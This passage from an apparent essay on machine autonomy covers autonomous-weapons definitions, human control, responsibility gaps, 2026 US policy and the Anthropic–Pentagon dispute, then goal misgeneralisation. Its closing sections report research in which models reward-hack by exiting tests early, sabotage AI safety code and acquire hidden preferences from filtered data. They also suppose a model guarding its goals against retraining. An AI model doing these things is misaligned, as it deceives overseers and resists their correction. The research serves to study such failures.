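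The ministry's definition has merit because it is closer to self-government than the American one, and a sceptic about machine autonomy could accept it. But it meant that British policy ruled out almost nothing. The government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and under this definition it could have said the same even after buying Harpies. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments. By 2022 the ministry instead opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without appropriate human involvement, which is much closer to the ICRC's wording.

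China achieved a similar effect in a different way. In a 2018 paper for international talks, it described the weapons at issue as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a state would give up very little by agreeing to ban it.

A broad definition has the opposite problem, since a ban on everything it covers would take away the guns that protect ships from missiles. The ICRC avoids this by asking states to prohibit only autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, the area, the length of the attack and the presence of civilians. A Phalanx firing at missiles over open water would probably be allowed, but a Harpy would need limits on where and for how long it searched.

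The Pentagon also separates its definition of autonomous weapons from its rules for approving them. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Weapons that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack are exempt if an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets, so Phalanx is autonomous but needs no special approval. Some exclusions are harder to justify by what a weapon does. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines or to autonomous systems for cyber operations, according to GlobalSpec, which catalogues it. Yet a landmine attacks without any further action by whoever laid it, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

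### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human "in the loop", though many people take it to mean that a person must approve every attack. A commander can exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to use the weapon at all, where to send it and what it may attack.

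Just Security reports that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that they had deliberately left the directive's phrase on appropriate judgement vague, because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings. Some of the directive's requirements are firmer. Engineers must test a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. People who authorise or operate it must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to a summary hosted by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

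The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that began using it in 2013. Article 36 wanted people to control individual attacks, and it included "meaningful" to rule out token control. Its example of token control was someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on. The United States used almost the same example in a 2018 paper to argue for its own wording. It argued that an operator who presses the button by reflex may control every part of the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement. Both sides agree that pressing the button isn't enough, but they differ over whether a person needs to be involved in each attack.

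Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the campaigners' phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Applied to machines, this gives two conditions:

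- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" includes the people and procedures as well as the weapon. Neither condition requires anyone to steer the weapon. This is a looser idea of control than Dennett's, since he would say that nobody on the ground controls a Harpy after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the legal question is whether an attack follows people's reasons, regardless of who or what makes the corrections.

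### An operator with twenty seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, which Israeli intelligence officers said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

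If the officers' account is right, no autonomous weapon was involved under any of the three definitions, because a person approved each target. Even so, the officer and the software together can fail the tracking condition by not responding to the reason that matters most. Suppose the software has marked a man because he is using a phone that once belonged to a militant. That is a decisive reason not to attack him. But if his entry looks like all the others, and the officer can't find out about the phone in 20 seconds, the strike will go ahead whether or not he is a militant.

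The attack could still meet the tracing condition. The officer may know how often the software is wrong and understand that people will blame him for a mistaken strike. If nobody has explained the software to him, an investigator can look to the commander above him, who accepted the error rate and set a pace that left 20 seconds for each decision. Someone would then be responsible for an attack that was not under meaningful human control. This is possible because an attack can satisfy tracing, which concerns who understood the system, and still fail tracking, which concerns how the system behaves.

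An operator can have just as little time but better control. A sailor with five seconds to stop a Phalanx does not consider each missile carefully, but the captain has decided beforehand when to switch on automatic mode, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Tracking can still fail. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, which the battleship USS Missouri had released. The gun responded to the radar echo but could not take account of the friendly ship nearby, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

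The conditions are hard to use as a legal test. Every system tracks some reasons and misses others, so someone has to decide which reasons are relevant and how many failures to accept. A commander, an engineer and a civilian under the flight path may disagree about which reasons are relevant. Still, the conditions allow a kind of test that the phrase "a human in the loop" does not. A tester can change one important fact, such as who is holding the phone, and see whether the attack still happens.

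### The responsibility gap

Tracing assumes that there is somebody to find. The philosopher Andreas Matthias denied that there always is in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerned machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have already surrendered, and asked whom a court could try. Together their arguments run roughly as follows:

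1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
2. The designer of a weapon that learns can't foresee or control what it will do.
3. The commander who sends it into battle can't either.
4. The weapon can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So when such a weapon kills wrongly, nobody is responsible.
6. It is wrong to fight with weapons for whose killings nobody can be responsible.
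7. So it is wrong to use these weapons.

Premise 1 can mean two things. If people have to foresee a particular death to be responsible for it, almost nobody who uses artillery is responsible for the deaths it causes. If they only have to foresee the kind of harm, premises 2 and 3 look weak. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes one bus in fifty for an armoured vehicle doesn't know which bus it will hit, but can foresee that it is likely to hit one on a road full of buses. Courts already hold people responsible for taking unreasonable risks.

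The argument works better for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. A trained image classifier may be accurate in every test and then fail because of a shadow that no engineer thought of. But armies also have accidents with ordinary missiles that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and few people conclude that missiles are immoral. Sparrow would say that his aircraft is different because it chose to attack the prisoners. He thinks soldiers owe it to their enemies that somebody accept responsibility for killing them, and that an army fails to do this if it leaves the choice to a machine.

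Sparrow's reply shows that he had in mind weapons like his aircraft, which acts on reasons of its own and so is close to what the British Ministry of Defence called autonomous. Phalanx and Harpy don't learn during an attack, and engineers can describe the conditions under which each will strike. The argument therefore applies most strongly to weapons that hardly exist, and much less to most of those the Pentagon and the ICRC count as autonomous. Weapons that rely on trained software fall in between. Russia's V2U drone may be one. Just Security reports that it can use AI to select and attack targets without an operator, but little is known about its accuracy or how Russian forces use it.

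### Who remains answerable

In *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson argue that more capable machines don't by themselves create a responsibility gap, because people decide which tasks to delegate to a machine, how much freedom to give it, who must test it, who may send it out and who must explain what happened. Those who make these decisions remain answerable for them, even if they couldn't predict everything the machine would do. Similarly, a hospital manager who puts an untrained nurse in charge of a ward is still answerable if the nurse gives a patient the wrong drug.

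This reply works against premises 2 and 3, because it moves responsibility from the moment of the attack to the earlier decision to delegate. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the attack. Noorman and Johnson think that whether a gap appears depends on human choices, and people can choose badly. They can leave duties so vague that each office blames another, or they can put all the blame on the person nearest the machine, who may be an operator with 20 seconds to press a button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

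The arrangements that Noorman and Johnson rely on need staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach these tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitored a weapon in use, people would struggle to explain what it did.

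Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber go further than Noorman and Johnson. In *Human-machine autonomies* (2016), they argue that autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement of people, software, sensors and procedures, rather than to a person or a machine separately, and that changing one part changes what the others can do. A Reaper crew chooses its targets, for example, but it relies on camera images and chooses among people already marked as suspicious in an intelligence database. On this view, the question of whether the drone is autonomous leaves out too much of what happens.

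Suchman and Weber hold that people can still be responsible when autonomy belongs to a whole arrangement of people and machines, because people put the arrangement together and can change it. Their view also points to a weakness in definitions that apply only to "weapon systems". Just Security notes that AI already automates or advises on steps before a weapon fires, and that most of the autonomy may in future lie outside the weapon. If software draws up the target list, proposes the order of attack and assigns the aircraft, a directive that covers only the aircraft will leave out most of what has changed.

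### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions and future practice as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true now, but the directive doesn't require it, as Horowitz showed.

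On 5 June, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December no new version appeared to be public. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That comes close to remote control. The requirement would make little sense for a weapon that has to work where the enemy jams radio, unless "as needed" means before launch.

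A week after Trump's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If the provision became law, changing it would take another act of Congress, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite a directive.

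Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it should begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is mainly to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. An operator may choose every target for many of these weapons, so the command's name is a poor guide to how much its machines will decide.

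### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a contract dispute made these definitions front-page news. Anthropic had allowed the military to use its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, weapons development and offensive cyber operations, but refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes.

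According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. It doubted the models' self-sufficiency but did not claim that Claude would follow goals of its own. Its objection would weaken if models became reliable enough. The two sides differed in practice because American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" could include a use that Anthropic had ruled out.

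On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. As Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains, she found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and she called the designation "illegal and baseless".
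- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a technology works. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, however noble its intentions.

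The two rulings are compatible because the law in the California case concerns an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case doesn't require a bad motive. As the Washington court reads the law, a designer who limits what a machine will do for its operator is a source of risk. The June memorandum reflects the same view. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

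The Pentagon has a serious argument. Commanders answer to an elected government for the use of force, and people could die if a model refuses a lawful order during an operation. If Noorman and Johnson are right that whoever delegates is answerable, commanders may reasonably want that decision to be theirs. But a company that designs and supplies a model for selecting targets, while believing the model can't do this reliably, has also decided to delegate and would have to answer for it. The tracing condition requires someone who understands the system, and the people who best understand a frontier model probably work for the company that trained it.

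Both sides expected people to set the limits, so the dispute was about which people should do so. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous" covers a weapon that an operator supervises but doesn't direct. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude could choose targets reliably.

### The treaty talks

For more than ten years, governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments disagree about whether these weapons also need specific prohibitions.

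The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of that year. Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

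*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The final text instead has governments "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. A group of government experts will write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

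Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Drafts from 2025 described the weapons by whether they select and engage targets without human intervention, much as the Pentagon and the ICRC do, and combined the rival phrases into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But the countries that most want freedom to develop such weapons can still block the instrument or insist that it be voluntary.

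States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after that convention produced weaker rules than many of them wanted. More than 160 countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel never did.

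## Assigned, derived and learned goals

The Pentagon and Anthropic both expected people to set Claude's limits. The second premise of the sceptic's argument against machine autonomy is that people also set a machine's goals, and the third is that following limits or goals set by others is not self-government. There is little reason to doubt the second premise for a lander, but more for a trained system. The third is hard to defend when applied to people, because they did not choose their genes or their parents.

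### One task, three kinds of goal

An assigned goal is one that a designer or operator explicitly gives the machine. A derived goal is one that the machine works out for itself as a means to an assigned goal. A learned goal is one that training produces in the machine, whether or not anyone intended it.

Suppose operators tell a rover to drive to a rock. Reaching the rock is its assigned goal. Deep sand lies in the way, so the software steers for a gap between two boulders, and reaching the gap is a derived goal. The operators didn't mention the gap, and it matters only as a way to reach the rock.

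Engineers wrote the rules that Perseverance's path planner uses to rank paths, so it needs no learned goal. A different rover could learn to drive by trial and error in a simulator. If the target rocks in the simulator always stood on high ground, the rover might reach every one and still have learned only to drive uphill. Its designers might not find out until someone sent it to a rock on low ground.

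A coding agent's learned goal can also differ from the one its operator assigns. If the operator tells it to make a set of tests pass, finding the faulty function and installing a missing library are derived goals. What the agent has learned to pursue depends on its training. If a program rewarded it for each passing test, it may have learned to repair code or to increase the number of passing tests. Both goals earn the same reward as long as repairing the code is the only way to make more tests pass. Once the agent can edit the tests, it can earn the reward without repairing the code.

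Derived goals give little reason to doubt the sceptic's second premise. An operator who asks for the rock has implicitly asked for any reasonable step towards it, and even an unreasonable step serves the operator's end. A stronger kind of autonomy would require goals that do not come from an instruction, even indirectly.

### Systems that generate their own goals

Two computer scientists, Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, made such goals the defining feature of autonomy. They wrote their definitions in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software, and sorted everything into three nested classes:

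- **Object:** anything with a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
- **Agent:** an object with at least one goal, which may be somebody else's.
- **Autonomous agent:** an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can produce goals.

On this scheme, even a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves the drinker's purpose. It goes back to being an object when nobody is using it. The cup can't be autonomous, because it can't produce a goal. Unlike goals, motivations do not describe a state of the world to bring about. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

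Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous agent is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. The robot normally generates goals to do with tyres. When its battery runs low, it replaces them with a goal to recharge, and when it is about to overheat, it generates a goal to pause. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

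Motivations are meant to stop a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, there would be no first agent to supply them. But if a factory robot is motivated by achievement, that motivation stops the regress only inside the robot, because somebody at the factory decided that achievement would mean fitting tyres. A sceptic will therefore say that the robot's goals are still derived from an assigned goal, which was built in so that no one has to repeat it.

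*Autonomy*, a later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, distinguishes the ability to generate goals from independence. An agent that needs help to reach a goal it generated is still autonomous in their sense. A prisoner, for example, has plenty of goals but can do little about them. A coding agent may work for hours without help on a goal that came entirely from its operator. Goal generation is therefore separate from self-sufficiency and self-directedness, and a machine could have a great deal of both without generating its own goals.

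The philosopher Pim Haselager asked in 2005 what makes a goal one's own. According to *Autonomy* (2007), a blog post about his article, he accepted that robots do not choose their goals but argued that they might still own some. In his view, a goal belongs to a robot if it arises from the robot's body and control system continually working to maintain homeostasis, keeping internal conditions within the limits the robot needs to function. A robot that regulates its energy is then pursuing a goal of its own, although it is not free to ignore that goal.

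Under Haselager's test, the factory robot owns the goal of recharging but probably not the goal of fitting tyres, because it will keep working whether or not the cars have wheels. A coding agent owns neither its assigned goal nor the derived ones, because the servers it runs on are unaffected if its code fails a test. Awkwardly, the test also implies that a phone owns a goal when it dims its screen to save its battery, since it is regulating its energy. Haselager could answer that an engineer wrote the phone's rule. He thought robots would become more autonomous if simulated evolution, rather than a programmer, produced such behaviour.

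His account separates owning a goal from choosing it. A person's hunger is their own even though they didn't choose to get hungry. If that is right, the third premise is too simple, because a goal can come from elsewhere and still belong to whoever has it.

### Whether an AI could revise its final goal

Owning a goal is still less than Kant asked for when he required a will to give itself its law. In 2020 the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, argued that a machine could in principle meet something like Kant's standard by deciding for itself what its final goal should be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Totschnig did not claim that anyone could build such a machine yet. His target was a view he found in Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who write about the long-term risks of AI, which he called the finality argument:

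1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. If it gives up that goal, the goal is less likely to come about.
3. So, judged by the current goal, giving it up is a bad action.
4. So a rational agent will never change its final goal.

Bostrom illustrates the danger with an AI whose makers tell it to produce paper clips. It becomes vastly more intelligent than people and turns everything in the universe into paper clips, because its intelligence helps it find ways to make them but gives it no reason to stop. By the same argument, if people could give such an AI the goal of serving humanity, it would keep that goal just as firmly.

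People do change their final goals, as when someone gives up a political cause for their family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that such a person never had a single final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences, with different ones prevailing at different times. Totschnig grants that this is sometimes true but raises two further objections.

An agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, so what the goal means to it can change as it learns. An AI told to make paper clips might decide that an object isn't a paper clip if there is no paper left to clip, and it would then stop long before it had used up the universe. Writing the goal in technical terms would not fix its meaning, because science changes too. Someone who today received a chemist's order to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, would have to either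 give up or work out what the chemist would have wanted had he known about oxygen.

Totschnig also objects that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is worth pursuing only because of some value it serves, so it would abandon a goal that served none.

The first objection gives good reason to think that people could not predict how a very intelligent machine would interpret its instructions. Totschnig's claim that this reinterpretation amounts to full autonomy for practical purposes is too strong. A clerk who interprets a badly worded order has not chosen the job, and engineers' uncertainty about a lander did not make it independent. The second objection, if it worked, would show that a machine could actually revise its goals, but it gives too little reason to think that a machine that knew its goal had no justification would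 care. Most people know that a taste for sugar helped their ancestors more than it helps them, and they still like sweet food. An AI might likewise understand where its interest in paper clips came from and keep making them.

Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, rejects the finality argument for a more practical reason. The argument requires an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score and predicts the results perfectly, and no real system can do either. A system short of time may settle for an action that scores well enough, and one with a faulty model of the world may alter its own goal without expecting to. Many planning programs aim for a state that they either reach or do not, rather than maximising anything, so a program of this kind would stop once it had made enough paper clips.

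An accidental change would not support Totschnig's argument, though. Someone who becomes ambitious as an unexpected effect of their medicine has not revised their goals, and neither has a machine that damages its own scoring formula. Dennis also questions whether revision is necessary. An AI might have the fixed goal of doing good for humanity, and take up or drop lesser goals, such as making paper clips, as circumstances change. She doubts that such a system would be only weakly autonomous just because its highest goal stays the same.

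Segerdahl (2022), who works on research ethics at Uppsala University, suspects that the whole discussion consists of projecting human self-images onto future machines. This is a fair warning for both sides, because the finality argument applies the scoring formulas of present machines to a being unlike any of them, and Totschnig gives his AI something close to a philosopher's conscience.

### The objection from human origins

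Even an AI that revised its final goal would be guided by values it got from somewhere. People's appetites likewise come from their genes, and most of their early beliefs about what is worth doing come from parents and schools. If having goals set by others rules out self-government, and genes and upbringing count as "others", then nobody governs themselves and the sceptic has not found anything special about machines.

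Philosophers have tested this with manipulation arguments, which describe a person whose goals someone else has engineered. Proponents claim that this person is not free, then argue that ordinary people are no freer if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

In Alfred Mele's version, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, atom by atom in a woman called Mary, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, grows up to be sane and thoughtful, with excellent self-control and values he endorses on reflection. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides to do what Diana planned, and does it. The zygote argument then runs:

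1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and any other zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for what they do.

Mele set out the argument without endorsing its conclusion. Derk Pereboom, who does think that determinism would rule out responsibility of this kind, takes smaller steps. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he describes Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. In every case Plum acts on desires that he endorses, and he would have acted differently if he had seen strong enough reasons to. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes:

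1. Neuroscientists produce it from moment to moment by remote control.
2. Neuroscientists programmed it into him at the start of his life and have left him alone since.
3. His family and community trained him into it when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe, and his genes and surroundings produced it.

Most readers excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so they should excuse him in the fourth as well. He thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases.

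Machines fit Pereboom's series quite well. A remotely piloted drone resembles the first Plum, a rover with hand-written software resembles the second, and a trained AI model is something between the second and the third. If Pereboom is right, neither these machines nor the engineers who made them are self-governing in the sense that responsibility requires. A sceptic who wants to treat people differently has to find a difference between cases in the series that justifies doing so.

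Whether an agent is autonomous may depend on how it acquired its goals. Mele developed this view in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), and *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) applied it to robots. In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. The two now have the same priorities and would defend them equally well, but Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

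Mele holds that a value is not authentically someone's own if it is compelled, meaning that they can't get rid of it and did not arrange this themselves. He extends the idea to an agent whom a devil creates with such values, even though the agent had no earlier values to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. They argue that even if engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, it would lack autonomy because the engineers gave it its basic values and it can't shed them. Learning would not help, since a robot needs an objective before it can learn anything, such as a reward function (the formula that scores its behaviour), and somebody has to program that objective.

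But babies are also born with drives they can't shed. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the kind of cause matters, but they also accept that a value can be compelled without any person behind it, so it doesn't separate the two cases to say that the machine's drives came from an engineer and the baby's from evolution. Their example of a soldier's son gives a better answer. He takes over his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and after years of killing gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone can imagine a robot doing that. On this reply, a designed machine is not autonomous if it can never abandon its values, but it might be if it could examine and abandon those its designers gave it. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a question for engineers as well as philosophers.

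Other philosophers consider only how the agent governs itself now. Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible for acting on desires they identify with, however they came to have them. In 2008, Michael McKenna went through Pereboom's cases in reverse. He started with the fourth Plum, who seems like an ordinary murderer, and argued that if nothing relevant changes between the cases, the first Plum may be responsible too. In Ernie's case, taking this approach means rejecting the first premise, because Ernie deliberates as well as any careful adult. Diana's plans for him don't take away his self-control, just as a farmer's hopes for an heir don't take away his daughter's.

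On this second reply, a designed machine's origin does not prevent it from being autonomous. It would not matter that a company had built the machine to make money, as long as the machine could now weigh its goals and act on the result. But the reply also implies that Beth is autonomous again the morning after the brainwashers finish, which many people will find hard to believe. Part of what seems wrong in her case, though, is that she lost her earlier values, and a newly built machine has none to lose.

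Dennett also judges autonomy by present self-government, but he adds a condition. Sam Harris had mocked such views with the line "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." Dennett replied that Harris was right, because loving your strings involves protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping some of your thinking private. On this view, ongoing manipulation threatens autonomy, but past causes do not. Plum's autonomy is therefore threatened in the first case of Pereboom's series, where neuroscientists continue to control him, but not in the later cases.

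Current AI models do badly by this standard. Their designers can copy them, test them in thousands of invented situations and retrain them if they dislike the results, and an operator can replace their instructions during a task. A model that guarded its goals against all this would be more autonomous in Dennett's sense, and its designers would find it much harder to correct.

### The agent that ran past the coin

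Reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system can pursue something else. Hakli and Mäkelä's assumption that a robot's reward function is its most basic value is therefore often wrong for trained systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), is the standard demonstration. They trained a system to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

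The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it used these skills for the wrong goal. In the training levels, running to the right always led to the coin, so pursuing the intended reward led to the same behaviour as pursuing the goal the agent appears to have. The behaviour differed only in levels the agent had never played.

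A person watching the scores might not have noticed this. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. A baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time because the coin was often on the way. The standard agent did only 3.63 percent better, and that gain may have come from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues checked what the agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates how well the game is going gave its highest values just before the wall. So two parts of the same agent had learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin.

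In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. It isn't clear which goal the designers had "set", since their reward fitted yellow things and lines equally well. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half. In training, collecting keys had been a means of opening chests, much like a derived goal, but the agent now pursued it for no further purpose.

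The researchers compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having them. Evolution caused those concerns, but it would be strange to say that it assigned them.

Designers set a learned goal only to the extent that their tests can separate it from the alternatives. Beyond that point they cause the goal without setting it, so the sceptic was wrong to hold that whoever runs the training sets whatever results. Control requires feedback, and the CoinRun designers had it on every training level, but they could not tell from it which of the two goals the agent was learning, because both earned full reward. Once they knew about the problem, they could reduce it by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, which made the agent go for the coin much more often.

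### Unintended goals in language models

The same kind of failure occurs in systems that use language. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" It seemed to have learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

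*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates this from cases in which models acquire unwanted goals because the goal people give them is a poor substitute for what people want. It cites an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no more likely to answer correctly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, warns that in a long task even a small difference between the goal given and the one intended can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. That seems likely, though the review gives no figures for how often it happens.

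*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes an experiment similar to the example of the coding agent and its tests. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early with a signal that means success. They then trained it on real tasks where they knew these tricks would earn reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways they had not rewarded, and when they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

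When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both versions, so a brief explanation had changed what the model learned from it. Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model the tricks, the 12 percent figure does not show how often ordinary models behave this way.

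Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an odder case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent afterwards. The researchers were looking for this effect, but another designer could have read every line of the data and chosen it carefully without knowing that it would produce a preference for owls.

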